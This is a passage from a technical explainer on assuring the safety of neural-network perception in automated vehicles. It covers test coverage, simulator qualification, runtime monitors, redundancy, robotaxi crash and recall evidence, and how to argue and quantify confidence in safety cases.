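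High neuron coverage is weak evidence of safety. The two-neuron network from the earlier example reaches full coverage with one test, because the input (1, 0.5) activates both neurons. If the right answer is class A only when x2 is above 0.3, the network passes that test but is wrong at (1, 0.25), where the same two neurons are active. Coverage does not measure how the activations combine, which determines the network's answer.

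A more serious objection to neuron coverage is that aiming for it could make a test set worse. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues experimented on larger networks, generating test images to increase coverage. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, contained less natural-looking images and led to a more uneven mix of predicted classes.

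### How far simulation results carry over

Simulation allows millions of tests, including ones too dangerous to stage with real people. But the results apply to the road only as far as the simulator reproduces whatever makes the network fail. In the earlier shuttle example, low sun caused about 74% of the misclassifications. A simulator that always places the sun overhead, as SMIRK's operational design domain does, would give an error rate of about 0.00018 for the shuttle instead of 0.00068. Running more simulations would reduce the statistical uncertainty in that estimate but would not correct it.

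Engineers can check a simulator by repeating some of its scenarios on a test track and comparing the detector's outputs. This works well for common errors. If the simulated miss rate is 1%, around 800 independent real tests give an 80% chance of detecting a real rate twice as high. If the simulated rate is one in 10,000, the same check needs roughly 80,000 real tests, more than twice the 29,956 needed to establish the limit on the road without any simulation. For rare failures, engineers therefore have to justify a simulator by how well it reproduces particular effects, such as glare, wet asphalt or the noise of the actual camera.

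Until recently, no internationally agreed way existed to judge whether a simulator was good enough. On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published *Qualification of virtual test environments* (ISO/PAS 34506). It sets criteria and procedures for simulators used to evaluate automated driving systems, both in closed loop and in open loop, where the system's actions do not affect what happens next.

Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the scheme examines how the simulation environment performs, how developers built it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the results to support an application under UN Regulation No. 185, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible.

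The ISO document excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor models, which leaves a large gap for perception. The sensor model generates the pixels or lidar points that the network receives, so a qualified simulator could still produce images on which a detector performs much better than on the road. The developers of a perception component therefore have to validate the sensor model separately, by comparing simulated and real sensor data and the network's errors on each.

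## Monitoring, redundancy and evidence from operation

A perception network that has passed its tests will still make errors in use, including some in situations that no test set or simulator contained. Engineers therefore add mechanisms that limit the harm. A runtime monitor rejects or flags outputs that the system should not trust. A redundant channel performs the same perception task by other means, and a fallback keeps the system safe when perception fails. Records of the system's behaviour in service also provide evidence for or against the safety case.

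### How runtime monitors work

The simplest monitors check whether the system is inside its operational design domain. They compare measurements such as position, speed or rainfall with fixed limits, so engineers can verify these monitors like ordinary software.

Other monitors, such as SMIRK's filter, check for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the network's training data. Another method, which needs less computation than SMIRK's, calculates a few properties of each image, such as its brightness, and rejects the image if any value is more extreme than in nearly all training images.

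Monitors can also use the network's own uncertainty. Most detectors attach a score to each object they report, and the system can ignore objects with low scores. This works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 95% of detections with a score of 0.95 are correct. Detectors score only the objects they report, so a person the detector misses entirely has no score to check. Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

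Plausibility checks can reveal some of these misses. A person 12 metres ahead of the campus shuttle cannot vanish within a thirtieth of a second, and a clear road in the camera image is suspicious if the lidar measures something solid there. In the Tempe crash, the software had changed its classification of the woman twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, so a check for unstable classifications could have raised an alarm then. A check that compares frames over time cannot reveal a person whom the detector misses in every frame, because the output stays consistent.

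### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The shuttle's network may correctly detect a person in a carnival costume although its training data included no such costume, and may miss a person in a dark coat at dusk after training on thousands of similar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a trained network often misclassifies even some of its training inputs.

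In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed experimentally that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They argue for judging monitors instead by how many wrong predictions they reject. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* sets monitors the narrower target of intervening only when an error is hazardous.

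A network can also produce a confident output from a normal-looking image without detecting the features it normally relies on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding the output in such cases. It notes that guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA calls for monitoring the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation, but that established methods cover only the input and output.

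Engineers also need a detection rate for the safety case, which is how often the monitor catches unfamiliar inputs. They can measure how often it rejects normal inputs, but they can't measure the detection rate because nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) concludes that there is no reasonable way to justify an absolute detection rate for advanced methods.

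Simple checks are easier to quantify. Suppose a component is approved only for Germany, half of all uses outside its intended scope occur abroad, and a position check detects 99% of those. The check then detects 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. That figure still depends on an estimate of how people will misuse the component.

### How many errors monitors catch

A test on runway detection shows that simple monitors are far from solving the problem. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three monitors with a small YOLOv5 detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approved limits. The second checked the image for unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (how varied the pixel values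 are). The third compared the network's internal values for each detection with those from correct detections in training.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images, and the detector made at least one error on 20.2% of them. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Images wrongly rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
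| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Predictions on the images that passed all three checks were therefore only slightly more reliable than predictions on the unfiltered set.

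The test is strict in some ways. A predicted box counts as wrong unless it overlaps the true box by at least 0.7, and an image outside the operating limits should be rejected even if the detector is right. Dario and colleagues also chose a simple check of image properties for illustration. They conclude that the monitored system is not available often enough for safety-critical use.

They then degraded the images with blur, fog, brightness changes and noise. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The image-property check caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. In the thickest fog, this check rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was right on most of them. Under medium frosted blur, the image-property check and the internal check together caught only 29% of the errors.

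### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Redundancy seems to offer a better return. Suppose the shuttle has a camera channel and a lidar channel, each of which fails to report a person in one of every 1,000 encounters. The probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(camera fails) × P(lidar fails, given that the camera fails).

If a camera and a lidar each fail once in 1,000 encounters and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million encounters. If the lidar instead fails in 10% of the encounters in which the camera fails, both fail together once in 10,000.

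Measuring the last term requires a sample of encounters in which the camera failed. By the zero-failure rule, the lidar must succeed in 29 such encounters in a row before engineers can claim that it fails in fewer than 10% of them. If the camera fails once per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 29,000 encounters. To support the lidar failure rate of one in 1,000 that independence implies, they would need 2,995 camera failures and about three million encounters, which would take one shuttle about 170 years at two encounters an hour.

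The benefit also depends on how the system combines the channels. If the shuttle brakes when either channel reports a person, it misses a person only when both channels do, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one. If it brakes only when both report a person, false alarms become rarer, but the miss rate can reach almost two in 1,000. SMIRK has this weakness because it brakes only after both a radar alarm and a camera detection.

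Several findings suggest that learned components share failures. In the relabelling study by Penquitt and colleagues, three detectors with different designs had probably all learned to omit objects that KITTI's annotators had left unlabelled, so combining them would not recover most of those objects. A lidar network could have the same gaps if its annotators had labelled the scans from the camera images.

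The runway test shows that a network and its monitor can fail together. Under the strongest noise, the detector's error rate rose from 20% to 82%, while the share of errors caught by the monitor of internal values fell from 20% to 6%. The noise affected both because the monitor depends on values that the network computes. On ordinary images, the misses of the three monitors were almost independent. If they had been fully independent, all three monitors would have missed 49% of the errors, and they missed 52%. Near-independence on ordinary data therefore does not show that two mechanisms will fail independently under the conditions that cause most errors.

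Different kinds of sensor have different weaknesses, which is the main reason to combine them. Low sun blinds a camera but has much less effect on radar. Sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply, clock or mounting, or if mud covers them all. They can also interfere with each other, which was Uber's concern about the radar in its Tempe test car.

Conventional safety monitors often use a separate source of information to check an expert-written rule. Dario and colleagues note that this is difficult for computer vision because there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Two cameras with two networks are easy to install, but they are likely to share many failures.

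### Falling back to something simpler

Engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by giving the second channel an easier task. The shuttle could brake whenever the lidar measures anything more than 20 centimetres above the road in the shuttle's path and within its stopping distance. That distance is about 13 metres at 20 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking gentle enough for standing passengers (1.5 m/s²).

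The rule does not need a definition of a pedestrian, so programmers can write it directly and reviewers can check the code. It would also stop the shuttle for a cardboard box or a low branch, and it would not protect someone who steps out 5 metres ahead. The shuttle would still need the learned detector to predict where people are going, but if the detector missed a person standing in the road, that error alone would no longer cause a collision.

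A safe stop is the usual fallback when perception becomes unreliable. It suits a shuttle on a quiet campus better than a car in a fast lane, where another vehicle may hit it from behind. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop and has to break off the landing. Every fallback has some risk or drawback, so a monitor with too many false alarms can do more harm than good.

*RESCUE* (2026) measured this trade-off in simulation for robots controlled by learned models. In one test, a monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false alarm rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if that rate was at most about 1%. With another control model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate 7.04%. These break-even rates are based on the time a robot takes to complete a task and don't account for injuries. Preventing an injury is worth far more than saving a robot's time,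 so a vehicle could tolerate more false alarms, but its engineers would need to do the same calculation to find out how many.

People can also serve as a fallback. Waymo's robotaxis can request information about unusual situations from a remote human agent. This helps only if the software detects that it needs help, which is also a monitor's task.

### Drift and retraining

The operational profile drifts after deployment, as the shuttle's does in winter. Engineers can look for this drift by comparing recent recordings with the training data, but a monitor's settings can also go out of date.

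*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a robot monitor that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold in service. On most of the simulated test suites, the monitor raised false alarms in 8 to 9% of successful runs, compared with 8 to 23% for a fixed threshold. Under compound drift, when failures became frequent, the adjusting monitor's false alarm rate rose to between 19 and 37%.

The monitor flagged 94% of failing runs in one suite when it updated its threshold only after successful runs, but only 29% when it updated after every run, probably because including failures made them look normal. Learning only from successes is hard to apply to perception because a vehicle often cannot determine which of its outputs were right. If the shuttle fails to detect a person who then steps aside, the trip looks like a success.

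Setting a threshold also requires enough data to meet the false alarm target. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* used only five runs to set its threshold on real robots, too few for a 10% target. If the next successful run resembles those five, it has a one in six chance of producing a more extreme value than any of them, so even a threshold set at the most extreme of the five values would give false alarms on about 17% of successful runs.

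When drift or an incident leads engineers to retrain the network, only part of the safety case remains valid. The hazard analysis, the tolerable failure rates and most data requirements can usually stay. Engineers have to repeat the tests and point-level proofs because the earlier results apply only to the old weights. A monitor that uses the network's internal values also needs new reference values.

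Comparing the versions can preserve some of the older evidence. If the two versions give different outputs on a share d of the inputs met in service, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d.

Engineers can estimate d from recordings without labelling them, since they only have to check whether the versions' outputs agree. If they agree throughout 29,956 independent encounters, the zero-failure rule supports the claim that d is below one in 10,000. Retraining usually changes more outputs than that, and engineers then have to find out whether the changed outputs are better or worse.

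### What robotaxi mileage shows

Robotaxi fleets provide the largest body of evidence on how learned perception performs without a human driver. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
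|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's vehicles were in about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, against 58 expected for human drivers. Pedestrians were injured in 7 crashes, against 93 expected. The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, was for rear-end collisions. The published totals do not separate cases in which Waymo's vehicle was struck from those in which it struck somebody else.

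The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, which left 64 Waymo crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. The choice of which crashes to count adds to this uncertainty.

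IIHS's results varied by city. It found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

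Analysts object that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This lowers the injury rate, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. However, empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, because crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82% and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

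The figures are weaker evidence about deaths and about the current software. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it combines data from all software releases. At the current rate of about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles, a fleet driving five million miles a week would have one about every 18 weeks. Even if a new release doubled that rate, months could pass before the change showed in the data.

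Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough by evaluating it against acceptance criteria before deployment. It uses these crash statistics only afterwards, to check that process. This is sensible because a good record supports confidence in how Waymo approves releases, but a newly trained network has no record of its own. The statistics also cover the whole vehicle, so they do not give a failure rate for perception.

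### What the recalls revealed

Crash rates don't count dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and then drive past it. Waymo said that every affected vehicle had received a software update by mid-November.

Most of the recorded incidents happened after that. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to determine whether the update had worked. The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

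Nobody has published how often Waymo's vehicles meet a stopped school bus, so these 25 violations do not give a failure rate. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

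The cause is also unknown. A car that slows for a bus and then passes it may have detected the bus correctly. The error could be in reading the lights, keeping track of them or deciding when to move again. A count of detections would not reveal such an error, as in the Tempe crash.

Waymo's failures at freeway closures followed a similar pattern. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of its vehicles entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"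 warning*, reports that the state cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions, and an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says they covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives the number as 3,871. It also says that Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed lanes and knew of no collisions or injuries connected with them.

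The favourable crash statistics cover only surface streets, so they could not have revealed the freeway problem. In all these cases, a temporary signal, such as a stop arm, a closure sign or an officer's hand, overrides the usual rules of the road. Such situations make up a tiny share of the miles driven, so a fleet can fail at many of them and still have a low crash rate. Because the vehicles run common software, a weakness in one is likely to be present in thousands. Operators therefore need to count encounters with each kind of signal, and the failures in them, separately from crashes.

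## How much confidence a safety case justifies

A safety case can contain every required document and still have a false conclusion, as SMIRK's did for the construction worker. Some critics think the method itself makes such failures more likely.

### Criticisms and replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. A hazard analyst, by contrast, asks how the system could cause harm.

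The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. The official Nimrod Review of 2009, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

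The Review recommended making safety cases shorter, renaming them "risk cases" and having operators write them, rather than abolishing them. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) also accept that bias is a natural concern. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that reviewers usually come in late and only occasionally, so authors need to challenge their own case at every step.

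Authors also leave steps in the argument unstated. In many safety cases the lower claims strongly suggest the claim above them but do not guarantee it, and this gap may hide a serious flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require that the lower claims guarantee the one above, as far as possible.

Little evidence shows that safety cases reduce accidents, and this is the hardest criticism of them to answer. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that accidents are rare and that companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential, so researchers have little to compare. They also recount that Britain adopted safety cases because a government committee found in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged compliance without thought and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Those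 problems were a good reason to try another approach, but they do not show that safety cases work better.

### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

Assurance 2.0 uses the CAE blocks and side claims described earlier, with a stricter rule for each step:

(side claim and all subclaims) ⇒ parent claim.

For the campus shuttle, the side claim has to be that the two hazards are the only credible ones and that they are under control when they occur together. If the engineers cannot yet justify this, they can insert a side claim such as "something missing here", with no evidence below it, so that the gap stays visible.

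A deductive step does not make the conclusion certain, because its premises are only plausible. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets "indefeasible" confidence as the standard. The people making the case must have examined every credible doubt and be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

A recorded doubt is called a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, illustrated here with the shuttle:

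- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false: "The shuttle hit a dummy in last week's trial."
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: "The trial used a different camera."
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference: "Braking in time on a dry road does not show that the shuttle can do so on a wet one."

Anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. The affected claim then counts as unsupported until somebody investigates. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the claim is restored, and the record stays in the case for later readers who have the same doubt. If the investigation confirms it, the engineers have to change the argument or the shuttle. The claim remains "unsupported" rather than "false" because a trial with the wrong camera does not prove that the right one would fail.

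Engineers can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt if they show that the risk is small. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to judge each doubt and also consider how many there are. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis tool might be tolerable where a hundred would not be.

Using evidence in the argument takes two steps, a claim about what was measured and a claim about what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines rather than the fuselage, because the figures came only from aircraft that had survived, and those hit badly in the engines had not come back.

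Evidence should also discriminate between the claim and its opposite. One measure of its weight, which the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, is

weight = log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ].

The weight is zero if the evidence is equally likely either way, however impressive it looks.

A team can also write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. People who did not write the safety case should write it, and one strong defeater is enough for it to succeed.

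*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model would not enable cyberattacks. It found that the method does not indicate how much weight evidence needs, so practitioners have to set that threshold themselves. Perception poses a larger difficulty, because Bloomfield and Rushby's idea of justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. They wrote mainly about conventional systems, and nobody understands a large perception network that well. Engineers can still make the other steps of the argument deductive, but the claim about the network itself has to be statistical.

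### What a theorem prover found

In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) wrote a short argument about a pedestrian detector as a formal deduction and ran it through a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs.

A planner may treat everything outside the detector's boxes as free road, so Cheng and colleagues call a detection safe only if the predicted box fully contains the labelled one. They enlarge every predicted box by the largest factors needed for this anywhere in the training data, which in their example are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

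Their first argument had two premises:

1. On the training data, the enlarged box always covers the label.
2. The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain.

The conclusion was that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian in operation. Cheng and colleagues interpreted the second premise extremely strongly, as meaning that whatever holds for the network on the training data also holds in operation. Even so, the conclusion did not follow, because the argument lacked the premise that a label covers the actual person. It also lacked a rule that readers apply without noticing, that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. With both added, the prover could derive the conclusion.

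The rule is trivial, but the premise about labels is substantial and would be false for KITTI, given the label errors that Penquitt and colleagues found. The strong premise about representativeness is unrealistic for any road network. The proof therefore shows exactly what engineers would have to establish, but it does not show that the detector is safe. Enlarging the boxes also cannot help a person for whom the network draws no box, and boxes with 2.28 times the area could make a vehicle brake for people beside its path.

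The exercise also revealed a problem with calculating confidence numerically. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor divide belief between a claim, its negation and "don't know", and provides rules for combining these judgements. An assessor who was 100% sure of the two original premises might calculate 100% confidence in the conclusion, although it does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a result is at most an upper bound.

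### "Proved robust at 10,000 images, so safe in rain"

Suppose the shuttle's engineers write: "The detector was proved robust at 10,000 images, so it is safe in rain." This argument has at least eight hidden premises. Each has a natural defeater:

| Hidden premise | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The proofs are correct and apply to the installed network | The verifier has a bug, or somebody has retrained the network since | A separate check of the proofs, and a comparison of the weights |
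| The proved class is the true one | The network is robustly wrong on some images | Proofs against independently checked labels |
| The regions include what rain does to an image | Drops and reflections change pixels by far more than two grey levels | Paired dry and wet recordings, then proofs over a validated model of rain |
| The images represent rainy scenes | The team recorded them on dry days, without hoods or umbrellas | Image counts by rainfall, light and clothing |
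| Results carry over to images outside the regions | Hardly any new frame falls inside one | Independent encounters in real rain |
| Correct single frames are enough | A drop on the lens hides a person for several seconds | Tests on whole sequences with a wet lens |
| Detection in time on a dry road is in time on a wet one | The shuttle needs longer to stop | Braking trials on wet asphalt |
| Rain in service is no heavier than in the tests | A cloudburst exceeds anything in the data | A rain sensor that stops the shuttle, with tests of that response |

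To test the defeater about drops and reflections, the engineers photograph the same scenes dry and wet. They find that most pixels change by more than the regions allow. This confirms the defeater, and more proofs of the same kind cannot remove it. The engineers can stop running the shuttle in rain, which changes the claim, or look for different evidence. If they use proofs that cover simulated rain, a new defeater arises, which is that real rain looks different from the simulation.

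The original proofs contribute little weight of evidence. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 in rain and one that misses one in 100 could pass 10,000 checks on dry images about equally often, so the weight of those checks is close to zero. In 299 independent encounters in real rain, the better detector would succeed every time with a probability of 74% and the worse one with a probability of 5%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 15, and its base-10 logarithm gives a weight of 1.2.

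Even good evidence would leave some doubt. If the shuttle's limit on missed people must hold in rain alone, and it rains 9% of the time, one shuttle would need about 63 years of continuous driving to accumulate the 99,857 failure-free encounters calculated earlier. The engineers would have to rely partly on the lidar rule or keep the shuttle out of the rain.

### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers sometimes want a single number for their confidence in a safety case, for example as the starting point for conservative Bayesian inference. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for calculating one. Five used Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related statements, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the inventors' examples and checked whether the results still made sense.

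They found counterexamples for nine of the 12. For two others they had no worked example to reproduce, and the last example was unsuitable. The first two rows below concern one Dempster-Shafer technique, and the third a Bayesian network:

| Change to the example | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for one of 21 hazards becomes almost worthless | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| The analyst then counts 19 of the hazards as one | 0.765 | 0.079 |
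| Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 85% to 0.1% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

In the first row, strong support for 20 hazards obscures the fact that another hazard is uncontrolled. In the second, confidence drops sharply although the system and its evidence are the same. In the third, someone who completely distrusts the hazard analysis is still 86% confident that the system is safe. Another technique used a questionnaire that would rate a hazard log as highly trustworthy even if the two engineers who independently compiled and checked it were completely incompetent, as long as their incompetence was well documented.

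The supporting evidence was also thin. In the one experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's predictions typically differed from their ratings by about one point, but the researchers had calibrated the technique using the same students' answers. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should base a decision to deploy a critical system on these techniques without much better evidence.

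Bloomfield and Rushby's early formulas had problems too. One multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims, so 20 subclaims at 95% each gave an overall confidence of 36%. Deleting a piece of evidence could raise the result. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these formulas for general use.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a replacement method. Assessors calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument logically sound and resolved every defeater. The formula depends on how the subclaims support the parent claim. If they cover separate parts of the problem, the method takes a weighted average of the confidence in each. If they address the same problem in different ways, as testing and code analysis do, confidence can rise from the subclaims to the parent. The method then multiplies the result by the confidence in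 the side claim.

This rule handles the third row well. With 90% confidence in the subclaims and 85% in the completeness of the hazard list, the result is 76.5%. If confidence in completeness were 0.1%, the result would be 0.09%, although assessors should have rejected the argument long before confidence fell that low. The rule also handles the first row, because nobody should judge the subclaim about the uncontrolled hazard to be true.

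Bloomfield and Rushby's reply on counting hazards is weaker. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived and expect assessors to have less confidence in each smaller part. For perception, the number of parts is often arbitrary, since engineers could treat "clear weather" as one condition or divide it into ten. It is safer to give the ten parts together the same weight as the original subclaim.

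Quantification has a better use in showing what happens if the safety case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is the probability that the case is right, R₁ the risk if it is and R₂ the risk if it is not. Suppose the shuttle's case supports 3 failures per 100,000 encounters, the engineers are 99% confident in it, and the rate would be one in 100 if they were wrong. The combined rate is about 13 in 100,000, more than four times the claimed figure. Most of the risk comes from the 1% chance of a bad argument. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that a tiny claimed failure rate means little without very high confidence in the case behind it.

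A method of measuring confidence can handle every known counterexample and still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different assessors get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with low confidence have more accidents.

### Independent assessment

An assessor reviews a safety case without rebuilding it, but may commission separate analyses that produce new evidence. Formal independence does not guarantee a proper check. The Nimrod Review criticised the aircraft's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, for signing off the work without properly checking it. SMIRK's independent verifiers also overlooked the two versions of one limit.

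Assessors therefore need access to the raw results and enough time and authority to reject the case. They could test the rain argument by filming their own wet scenes and running the detector on them, which would be more informative than rereading the proofs.

A record of defeaters helps assessors see which doubts the authors have already considered, but it can mislead them if the authors list only easy ones. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) derives 16 criteria for such records from 46 papers. A card records what the doubt is, who raised it and with what expertise, when and where it applies, why it matters, and how the team resolved it. It also lists rejected arguments and the events that should reopen the question, such as retraining the network in the shuttle's case. Such cards would also have kept the kind of record of contributors that the SMIRK project removed.

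Gohar and colleagues tried the cards themselves on two systems and left studies with other users to future work. The cards make poor challenges easier to spot, but people still have to come up with good ones.

### Language models as critics and authors

Language models could help with the search for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested them on this task in two case studies, assessing whether the approach is feasible but not how accurate the defeaters are in meaning. The GPT-4 Turbo study addressed the same task that year, using a model that is now several generations old. According to Gohar and colleagues, research on defeaters has focused on finding them when engineers first write a case, and less on later audits and maintenance.

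A language model can also translate claims into a form that a logic program can analyse more strictly than the model can. Bloomfield and Rushby took part in experiments in which models such as ChatGPT turned each claim into an object, a property and an environment. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes using a logic program to analyse claims translated this way in Assurance 2.0 cases. Such a program could detect that the evidence concerns "detector, robust, dry images" while the claim concerns "detector, safe, rain". A mistranslation could hide the mismatch, so people still have to check the translation.

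To measure a model's value as a critic, researchers could remove known premises from finished cases and count how many of the missing premises it finds. Cheng and colleagues' missing claim about labels and SMIRK's two limits would be good test items. Researchers would also have to count false alarms. Suppose a case has 1,000 steps, ten of them faulty, and a model flags eight of the ten but also 5% of the sound steps. It flags about 58 steps, of which only eight are faulty. Checking them all may be worthwhile if each takes an hour, but reviewers who get used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss real faults as well.

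Using a model to draft a safety case is riskier than using it to criticise one, because a false objection wastes time, while a fluent argument with a missing premise can pass unnoticed. If the same model drafts the case and then challenges it, it may miss the same premise twice, just as two similar detectors can miss the same pedestrian. Automatic drafting also makes it easier to produce a document that looks complete without the thinking behind it, a fault the Nimrod Review criticised in a safety case written by people.

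## What standards and regulators ask for

The industry and the country determine whether a company must write a safety case and who reviews it. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer demands them. Approval rules are law, and an authority can keep a product off the market if the product does not meet them. For learned perception, the standards contain most of the technical detail, while the approval rules mainly cover what a manufacturer must demonstrate and to whom.

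### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers malfunctions. The integrity level of a hazard, from A (lowest) to D (highest), determines which methods the standard recommends for developing and checking the software. The standard is designed for software that engineers write from a specification, so it has no requirements for training data.

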